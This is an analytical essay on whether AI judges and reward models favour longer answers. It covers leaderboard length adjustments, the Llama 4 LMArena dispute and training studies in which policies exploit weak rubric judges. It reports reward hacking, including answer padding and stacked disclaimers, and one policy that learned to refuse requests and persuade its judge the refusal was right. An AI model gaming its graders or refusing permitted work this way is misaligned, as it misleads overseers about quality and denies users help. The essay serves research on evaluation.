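One argument for longer answers is that they can carry more information. A writer rarely knows which exception, warning or explanation a particular reader needs, and a reader can skip a paragraph that doesn't apply but can't supply one that is missing. People who vote for the fuller answer have seen both, so the vote alone isn't evidence of bias. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 essay, adds that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and that making a model more fun to use is valuable in itself. One of its examples is Starling Beta, a chat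 model that climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena after training with a reward model and PPO. Its answers grew longer, but according to the essay, the extra length helped the people rating them.

The argument against longer answers is that judges reward them for looking thorough. A rater can see in seconds that an answer has headings, caveats and forty separate points, but checking those points could take an hour. When raters reward length without checking, the person who acts on the answer has to search 600 words for one instruction and reads more false statements along the way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) compares the preferences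 of AI judges with a large set of more concrete tests of alignment and finds no correlation.

Longer, more detailed answers can be better from some models and only judged better from others. Interconnects praises Starling Beta but says that many models trained in much the same way "take it way too far" and get meaningless benchmark scores.

### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the disagreement is about whose judgment counts. A visitor to Chatbot Arena can vote after skimming two answers and never has to act on either. The family of the man with the swollen calf has to act on the advice, and a physician can tell whether it is right, so all three could rank the same two answers differently. The task matters too, because a lawyer preparing for a hearing may want every available argument, while the family needs one instruction.

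Readers with the same task can still differ on whether they want completeness or accuracy per claim. Suppose a correct claim is worth $v$ to the reader and a false one costs $c$. Leaving reading time aside, adding a claim that is correct with probability $p$ helps on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{v + c}$$

If a false claim does as much harm as a correct one does good, extra claims improve an answer as long as more than half of them are right. If a false claim does nine times as much harm, as a wrong dose might, more than 90% of them must be right.

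If a short answer makes 10 claims, 95% of them correct, and a long one makes 40 claims, 85% of them correct, the long answer has 34 correct claims instead of 9.5, but 6 false ones instead of 0.5. The long answer is better if a false claim does less than about four and a half times as much harm as a correct claim does good. Judges who count the points covered will prefer the long answer, but those who measure the error rate will prefer the short one.

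The ranking of two systems can reverse depending on what the grader measures. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) tested AI systems on research reports about 50 expert-level topics. An AI judge rated how well the reports fulfilled the request, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without web search 5.54 out of 10 and OpenAI's deep research system 4.79. On a separate check of the reports' claims against their sources, GPT-5.2 scored 2.11 and the deep research system scored 6.97. Part of this second gap arises because a model without web search has little to cite, so its claims may be unsupported even if they are true.

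### Making the weaker answer longer

The simplest way to separate length from content is to rewrite an answer at greater length without adding facts, then see whether the judge's preference changes. This works for the math solutions in *One Bias After Another*, which stay correct when padded. With advice or analysis, it is hard to add sentences without changing the quality. For example, defining a technical term adds no new advice, but a lay reader may need the definition.

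Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, with practicing lawyers as raters. They used 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle, such as summarizing a credit agreement or drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. In 1,530 comparisons between documents from different levels, the lawyers chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

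The excellent documents typically had twice as many words as the intermediate ones, and the longer document was the higher-level one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, so they chose the longer one at roughly the same rate.

To separate the two, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept each excellent document but had Claude write a new version of the intermediate one, which was now longer than the excellent document by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate document had about 1,500. The lawyers preferred the excellent documents 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original versions.

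A simple model divides the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that does not, and assumes that the reversal changes only the sign of $L$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving for the two parts gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points. The lawyers preferred excellent work more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and about two-thirds of that excess was associated with length. This share is uncertain because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

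This result is consistent with both views. The 1,500-word document is a new text rather than a padded copy of the old one, so it may cover points that the 500-word version missed, and the lawyers may have been right to prefer it. Yang, Chen and colleagues make the same point, and add that writing to a word target may change a text's quality in other ways.

Other details of the study favor the skeptics. The amount of extra length hardly mattered in the original comparisons. The higher-level document won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (at most 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). The lawyers would produce this pattern if they noticed which document was longer and gave it some credit, although diminishing returns from extra length could also explain it.

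The lawyers also worked fast, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about six minutes for all three pairs of documents in a task. Judging from the gaps in word count, the three documents in a typical task totaled roughly 4,800 words. Reading them in full in that time would require a speed of around 800 words a minute, more than three times an ordinary reading speed, so many of the lawyers must have been skimming.

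The lawyers' choices also varied with experience. Those with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level, longer document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with twenty years or more. The study does not show whether the senior lawyers had less patience for length or looked for qualities that the prompts did not vary.

The grading method mattered as much as the grader. When the lawyers scored documents against checklists that legal experts had written, the higher-level document came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level document 59.9% of the time, so it favored the longer document less than the lawyers did in theirs. When GPT-5.4 used the checklists, the higher-level document came out ahead only 42.7% of the time.

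The checklists award points for required content and subtract them for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material. In GPT-5.4's grading, the higher-level documents earned more points, but deductions erased their advantage. This is the same tradeoff between coverage and precision as in the 40-claim example. In the lawyers' grading, deductions made little difference to the rankings. Either GPT-5.4 caught faults that hurried lawyers overlooked, or it penalized things that were not faults.

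### Adjusting scores for length

A leaderboard can't repeat an experiment like this for every new model, so its operators adjust the votes they already have. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, rewarded long answers so reliably that developers could raise their scores by making a model wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

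$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \gamma_x + \beta\,\Delta L)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, $\theta_m$ is the strength of the model, $\gamma_x$ adjusts for the instruction, and $\Delta L$ is the extra length of the model's answer. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

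Chatbot Arena's version, called style control, does the same with human votes. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k\,(s_{A,k} - s_{B,k})\Big)$$

Each $s_k$ is a feature of an answer, such as its length or its use of markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold text). In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the leaderboard and Claude so low. The ranking changed after they controlled for length and markdown, and they offer style as the explanation for both positions.

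*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Some versions were trained further with DPO on preferences from different judges. The paper gives Arena-Hard scores before and after adjustment for style in general, and AlpacaEval scores before and after adjustment for length.

| Model | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, adjusted |
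|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 22.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rubric-guided judge | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

Arena-Hard compares models with GPT-4, whose score is fixed at 50%. Among the nine models in the full list, adjustment moves GPT-4 from eighth place to third and the original Qwen model from fifth to eighth. On AlpacaEval, adjustment reduces Qwen's lead over GPT-4 from 11.4 points to 0.9.

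The Skywork-trained model's Arena-Hard score drops by 4.8 points after adjustment, which Xie and colleagues read as a sign that the model relies on verbosity, but the model it started from drops by 8.5 points. Training with Skywork therefore gained 3.8 points before adjustment and 7.5 after it. On AlpacaEval, adjustment instead cuts the gain from 11.3 points to 5.3. The two benchmarks use different prompts and control for different features, so a single adjusted score is weak evidence about how much of a gain is real. The rubric-guided model is the only one of the nine whose Arena-Hard score rises after adjustment. However, Xie and colleagues took the other scores from an earlier paper, so differences in how the two groups ran the benchmark may contribute to this result.

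### What the adjustment removes

The coefficient $\beta$ combines the judge's preference for length itself with the value of the extra content. Suppose a model's answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's and it wins 69% of comparisons, which means the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.8. If $\beta$ is 0.3 per hundred words, setting the length difference to zero subtracts 0.6, leaving 0.2 and an adjusted win rate of 55%.

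If the judge's preference for length is pure bias, 55% is the right figure. If two-thirds of it reflects useful content, a fair correction would subtract only 0.2, and the right figure would be 65%. The votes fit both explanations equally well. If the extra 200 words waste readers' time, even 55% is too high, because it rates the model as if its answers were shorter than they are.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), extends the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. Arena describes the analysis as observational and acknowledges a similar problem, that positive answers may also tend to be better ones.

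Regression is even less able to separate the effects of length and quality when the two almost always coincide, as they did in the lawyers' original comparisons. The researchers had to create pairs in which they didn't.

One argument for adjusting for length is that it brings the benchmark closer to human opinion. According to *RainbowPO*, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge favored length more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the adjusted scores are free of length bias, because the voters' ranking also changed when Li and colleagues controlled for style.

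### Llama 4 on LMArena

A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much presentation can matter to voters. In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), Meta said that an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

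LMArena responded that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison reproduces the statement in a post dated April 8. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and changed its policies.

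In those comparisons, The Decoder (2025) found that Llama 4 consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The gap between the two versions is hard to explain by knowledge or reasoning ability alone, since both were variants of Maverick. But Meta's customization changed length, formatting and tone together, so we can't tell from this episode how many votes were due to length. We also can't conclude that voters chose badly. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality", and someone who wants a lively conversation may have good reason to prefer it. LMArena's complaint was about disclosure, since people who relied on the ranking to choose a model would have received a different one.

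### Judges with little preference for length

Some AI judges show almost no preference for length. Han and colleagues compared word counts with judge scores for all 800 reports in their main evaluation, 16 for each of the 50 topics, and found a correlation of −0.02. The rank correlation, which measures only whether longer reports tend to rank higher, was 0.10.

They also calculated the correlation for each topic separately, because an overall correlation near zero could hide a strong preference for length on some topics and a strong dislike of it on others. It fell between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 topics. With only 16 reports per topic, about 27 would be expected in that range if length and score were unrelated. The results are no more spread out than chance would produce, so they give no sign of preferences that cancel out.

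The judge's instructions may help explain this. The judge scored each report separately on 101 fixed items, many of which measured how well the report did something, not just whether it did it. It also had a domain expert's guidance on what each report should contain. A general impression of thoroughness can affect such scores less than it can affect a choice between two documents.

Still, a correlation of zero does not prove that the judge is unbiased, because a judge that mildly favors length would also produce a correlation near zero if the longer reports were slightly worse. Checking this would require comparing length with experts' ratings of the same reports. The scores in this analysis also exclude whether sources support the claims, so they provide little evidence about whether longer reports contained more errors.

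Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, found a relationship that changes direction. They built PolyBench, a benchmark of questions about polymers, and had the open model gpt-oss-20b grade the open-ended answers from 1 to 7. The correlation between length and score was 0.11 for answers from a trained version of Phi-4, 0.03 for a trained version of Qwen-2.5 and 0.15 for GPT-5. The average number of words at each score shows why these correlations are so weak:

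| Judge's score | Phi-4 | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| 3 | 66 | 50 | 103 |
| 4 | 63 | 51 | 63 |
| 5 | 66 | 64 | 255 |
| 6 | 72 | 69 | 143 |
| 7 | 37 | 28 | 92 |

Answers of a few words scored lowest, and for all three models the answers with top marks were shorter on average than those that scored 6. This may be because the judge rewards detail only up to a point, or because the averages pool different questions and the easy ones have short answers. The table therefore rules out a judge that scores on word count alone, but not one that favors the longer of two otherwise equal answers.

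Neither study graded answers from a policy trained to score well with its judge. Such answers may be longer in more of the ways that the judge overrates.

### Tasks that favor each view

The case for longer answers is strongest when readers have several needs that the writer can't foresee, have time to read, and can check what matters. Examples include legal research, background reports, and technical explanations in which a missing step makes the rest useless. In the lawyers' direct comparisons, the higher-level, longer documents did about equally well in litigation (67.3%) and in transactional work such as drafting agreements (66.5%).

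Under GPT-5.4's checklist grading, the higher-level document came out ahead 50.8% of the time in litigation but only 35.7% in transactional work. One possible reason is that an extra argument in a brief does little harm if it fails, while an extra or inaccurate provision in a contract can bind the client. This is a guess, because the checklists differ between tasks.

The case against long answers is strongest when one fact or action matters more than everything else, or when the reader can't easily spot an error. Both are true of urgent medical advice, such as what to do about a baby's fever. The case is also strong for questions with a single correct answer, because once the answer is complete, further claims can only explain it or introduce mistakes.

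Many everyday questions fall in between, and for these, whether more detail helps depends more on how long the answer already is than on the topic. Comparisons of ordinary answers mostly test whether a short answer gains from more detail, so they are weak evidence about the much longer answers that training can produce.

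## Training runs graded by stronger judges at every checkpoint

In 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues in *Rubric Dropout*, each trained small models against rubrics and had stronger judges grade the answers at regular intervals. In both studies, the score from a weak training judge kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had stopped rising.

### Two subjects and two training judges

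Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. They trained once on each subject with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, changing nothing else.

GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge, and when it disagreed with the panel of three stronger models, it was usually too generous. On the starting model's science answers, it gave credit that the panel denied on 19.8% of criteria and denied credit that the panel gave on 4.4%. In medicine, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. GPT-OSS-120B gave credit that the panel denied on around 5% of criteria in both subjects. A policy can learn to exploit this undeserved credit, and GPT-4o-mini gave two to four times as much of it as GPT-OSS-120B before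 training began.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

A rising proxy score can combine real improvement with mistakes in the policy's favor. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues examined only the credit that a policy had just gained. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject:

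$$E_t = \frac{\text{weight of criteria newly credited at } t \text{ and rejected by all three models}}{\text{weight of all criteria newly credited at } t}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits five equally weighted criteria in the answer about the swollen calf. If the whole panel rejects two of them and disagrees about another, the exploitation rate is 40%.

The researchers calculated this rate on 300 test prompts per subject. The table also shows how much longer the answers became over each run.

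| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 4.1× |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% → 75% | 2.4× |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8× |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6× |

In training runs graded by the weak judge, the whole panel eventually rejected about two-thirds of new credit in medicine and three-quarters in science. Model size had little effect on the rejection rate. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies earned higher gold scores.

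The exploitation rate describes only recent changes in the credit an answer receives. A policy probably makes the easiest real improvements first, so later credit comes increasingly from borderline criteria. Some criteria also switch between met and not met because the policy's answers vary at random, and each switch back counts as new credit. Both effects could raise the rate without any change in how the policy exploits the judge. But they should also have occurred in the strong-judge runs, where the rate did not rise, so they probably don't explain the whole increase.

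A policy with a high exploitation rate can still improve overall on the rubric. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was still 0.360 at step 450. In the science run, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then slipped to 0.353. Both policies ended with rubric scores well above where they started, and their loss was mostly further improvement they didn't make.

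### What the weak judge credits by mistake

For each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the judges' explanations and write one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types, illustrated here with the swollen calf:

| Type of mistake | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an examination today and the reason for it, but the answer gives no reason. |
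| Credit for something only implied | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that long flights raise the risk of a clot, but the answer only mentions the flight. |
| Credit for something similar | 29.4% | The criterion asks for an ambulance if he becomes breathless, but the answer recommends seeking help if symptoms worsen. |

In all three cases, the answer mentions the right subject but does not meet the criterion. This is a plausible reason for such a judge to favor length, since an answer that mentions more subjects has more chances to earn credit by mistake.

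GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies therefore do not seem to have started fooling the judges in a new way partway through. However, GPT-5.4 had to begin each sentence with "The verifier failed because it", so it had no way to report cases where the training judge was right and the panel was wrong.

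### Scores on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical policies on HealthBench every 50 steps. The grader, GPT-4.1, was neither a training judge nor a member of the panel.

| Step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
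| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The two runs were level at step 50. The weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the strong-judge run improved until step 350 and roughly held its score. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but their unrounded scores show a gain of 0.0782 and a loss of 0.0152, which is 19% of the gain.

A loss of 0.015 is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. For policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on medical rubrics, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports HealthBench scores with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014 over repeated runs. Choosing the highest of ten scores as the peak also exaggerates any later fall. But all five scores after step 200 were below the peak, and the panel's scores leveled off too. Together, these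 results are good evidence of a plateau, and a slight decline is likely.

At step 450 the two runs differ by 0.039, more than twice the weak-judge run's fall from its peak. Here too, stalled progress accounts for more of the gap than the decline does. A stronger judge does not always make this much difference. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, Zhang and colleagues got final HealthBench scores of 0.260 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 0.261 with the more capable gpt-oss-20b. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores were 0.140 and 0.158.

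### Higher rubric scores and lower ratings

In the medical run with the strong judge, the proxy and gold scores rose together, and the HealthBench score rose by almost half. But all of these scores depend on rubrics, and when the panel judged this run without a rubric, it preferred the starting model's answers.

Over this run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The table shows how the panel's 1-to-7 ratings, given without a rubric, changed from the starting model to the final policy. The first column of ratings is for 500 medical prompts with rubrics like those in training, and the second is for HealthBench prompts, where answers grew only from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

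| Change in rating | Medical prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On 432 of the medical prompts, a majority of the panel chose a winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won 86% of these comparisons when the panel used the rubric, but the starting model won 82% when it did not. On 70% of the prompts, the panel preferred the trained answer with the rubric and the original without it. (These percentages come from the published counts. The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4% for the first two.)

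Overall quality also fell in the other runs. By GPT-5.4's ratings alone, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Within each subject, responses grew more in length and lost more quality in the run with the weaker judge. These results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the judge's mistakes, because the choice of judge changed both.

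### What the rubrics reward

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly will miss what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail. The table shows the share of each kind that the answers met before and after training with the strong judge.

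| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
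| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

With these weights, a gain of one percentage point on the presence-based criteria offsets a drop of about ten percentage points on the absence-based ones. The policy can therefore add five useful facts and one false one and still raise its score, even if the judge detects the false one. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

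The imbalance arises because someone who writes a rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or waste the reader's time. Yang and colleagues print an extreme example from RubricHub, a rubric for a question that asks only at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include requirements for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two uses each of two names for the injury. One criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, but an opening sentence can satisfy it however long the rest of the answer is.

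The rubrics plausibly caused the growth in length and the loss of quality, but Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They did not train a policy on the same rubrics with more weight on the absence-based criteria. The strong judge's remaining mistakes may also have contributed, since the panel rejected at least 15% of the new credit even in this run.

### How much depends on the panel's instructions

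The instructions for judging without a rubric favor concise answers. On the medical prompts, the average change across the five qualities, weighted equally, is −0.79. Excluding conciseness brings the average to −0.26, and also excluding relevance, which the instructions tie to padding too, brings it to +0.02. The trained answers are much worse for a reader who wants a short, focused reply, but about as good for one who cares only about completeness, correctness and safety.

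The scale for factual correctness also penalizes long answers, because it counts errors rather than measuring the error rate. An answer with one or two incorrect claims scores 5, and an answer with three or four scores 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 15 claims would typically score 5 and an answer with 40 would score 3. The fall of 0.85 therefore suggests that readers would encounter more false statements, which matters in medicine, but it does not show that the policy became less accurate per claim. The study also counted claims separately and found more incorrect ones as training progressed.

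The result was weaker on HealthBench, where the starting model won 57% of the comparisons without a rubric, down from 82%. Leaving out conciseness turns the average change slightly positive, at about +0.05. A likely reason for the weaker result is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew by two-thirds instead of nearly tripling. The absence-based criteria that carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics cannot explain it, because the policy had not trained on them and the panel did not see them in these comparisons.

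Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of subject and judge, so they cannot say how much the ratings would vary between repeated runs. Their confidence intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test prompts. Rated quality fell in all four runs, so the direction of the change is fairly certain, but the exact difference between the weak and strong judges is much less certain.

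### A small fall in medicine and a large one in science

Yang and colleagues trained a different model family, Qwen3, on RubricHub rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The medical policies answered HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The science policies answered 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark that did not appear in training. The results here come from their standard runs, before they changed the reward to reduce exploitation.

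In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to 46% by step 600.

Smaller models followed the same pattern. The table compares each run's best gold score with its average over steps 400–600:

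| Model size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Comparing a peak with a late average slightly exaggerates each decline, but chance is unlikely to explain science scores that fall by 16 to 22 points in all three runs. The late science averages are at most about three-quarters of the peak, whereas the weak-judge science policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' study lost almost none of its panel score.

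Yang and colleagues also broke down the 8-billion-parameter model's answers at step 600 by criterion, leaving out criteria with negative weights:

| Share of criteria | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge marks as met | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Gold judge marks as met | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Overclaims | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Training judge rejects, gold judge marks as met | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The gold judge would therefore deny nearly half of the credit that the training judge gave, and in science it almost never gave credit that the training judge denied. These figures are not directly comparable to the exploitation rate, because they include everything the training judge credits at one checkpoint rather than only recent credit, and because only one model has to reject a criterion instead of three.

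### Whether truncation explains the science result

Late in the science run, every answer reached the maximum allowed length, where generation stops even mid-sentence. Some of the fall in the gold score may therefore come from answers that were cut off before their useful part.

Truncation could explain the fall from 67.5% to 46%, a loss of about a third of the credit. Cutting off the last third of an otherwise unchanged answer would have this effect if creditable content were spread evenly through it. The much smaller decline in medicine also fits this explanation, since Yang and colleagues mention the limit only for science.

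But the late answers also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little information. Under a length limit, this padding takes space from useful content, so the fall may result from padding and truncation together.

Truncation also does not directly explain why the two judges disagreed, since both graded the same text, but it may have contributed. If a heading promises a comparison and the answer stops before making it, a lenient judge may give credit for the heading while a strict judge does not. Giving credit for something only implied was a common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which also used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge.

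Yang and colleagues do not state the limit or test its effect. One test would be to give the same checkpoint a much higher limit and have the gold judge grade the complete answers. If the score returned to around 67%, truncation would be the main cause of the decline, but if it stayed near 46%, the main cause would be the policy's writing. Without such a test, the size of the science decline is weak evidence of how longer, complete answers would affect quality.

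The same problem may affect the weak-judge medical run in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which capped answers at 2,000 tokens during training. If the run's answers started at about 2,086 characters and became 4.1 times as long, they averaged roughly 8,500 characters by the end, or 1,700 to 2,100 tokens at four to five characters per token. The limit therefore probably cut off many of them. It is less likely to have affected the strong-judge medical run, because 5,778 characters is only about 1,200 to 1,400 tokens.

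### Runs in which the gold score kept rising

In some runs, the stronger judge's ratings never fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. A judge compared two new stories at a time, and the policies learned from its choices through an online version of DPO. The stronger, or gold, judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. It compared stories from checkpoints 10 steps apart, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings.

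The six best combinations of policy and judge reached their highest gold rating between steps 420 and 460, in runs of about 460 steps. Two peaked at the last step. Any lasting decline had therefore not begun when these runs ended, but quality might not have kept rising if they had continued.

Gold ratings for other combinations declined well before the end of training. When a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before choosing, the gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. A drop of 302 points means the gold judge would prefer the earlier checkpoint's story about 85% of the time. Against the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, policy size hardly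 affected where the gold score peaked.

A high gold rating did not always mean varied or original writing. In one run with a judge that gave its choice directly, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold rating peaked. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition across the whole set, but a person who asked the model for ten stories would notice it.

Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges found a rise in scores from the gold judge that was plainly misleading. They trained three policies for up to 1,200 steps. When trained against judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold scores and raised their peak, but did not prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty or giving the largest judge rubrics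 written by the gold judge.

The gold score of policies trained with judges that reasoned before grading rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the request and added text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct.

This happened only when the training judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 85.9 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. A version that learned to reason without those examples scored 85.1, yet policies trained against it showed the usual rise and fall. Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have given the training judge the same weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one also fooled the other.

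The same idea may explain why judges that reasoned first usually did worse in the story-writing experiments. The gold judge gave its choice directly, and training judges that did the same produced the highest gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may share preferences with the gold judge that have little to do with good writing. When they had a different, larger judge compare stories from two of the settings, it chose the story from the model trained against the direct judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

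### Other kinds of decline

A score can peak and then fall for reasons other than the policy exploiting its judge. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run with 321 training prompts in which the score on separate validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. Unstable training is a simpler explanation for this decline than exploitation, because the training score also fell, from an average of 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. A policy that was successfully exploiting its judge would have kept the training score high. Response length went up and down during the run, so steady growth in length does not explain the decline either.

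In mathematics, an answer key can replace the gold judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that under ordinary training with a language-model judge, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. A gold judge's dislike of long answers cannot explain this decline. The result confirms that judge-based training can reduce real performance, but on problems where a wrong final answer matters more than excessive detail.

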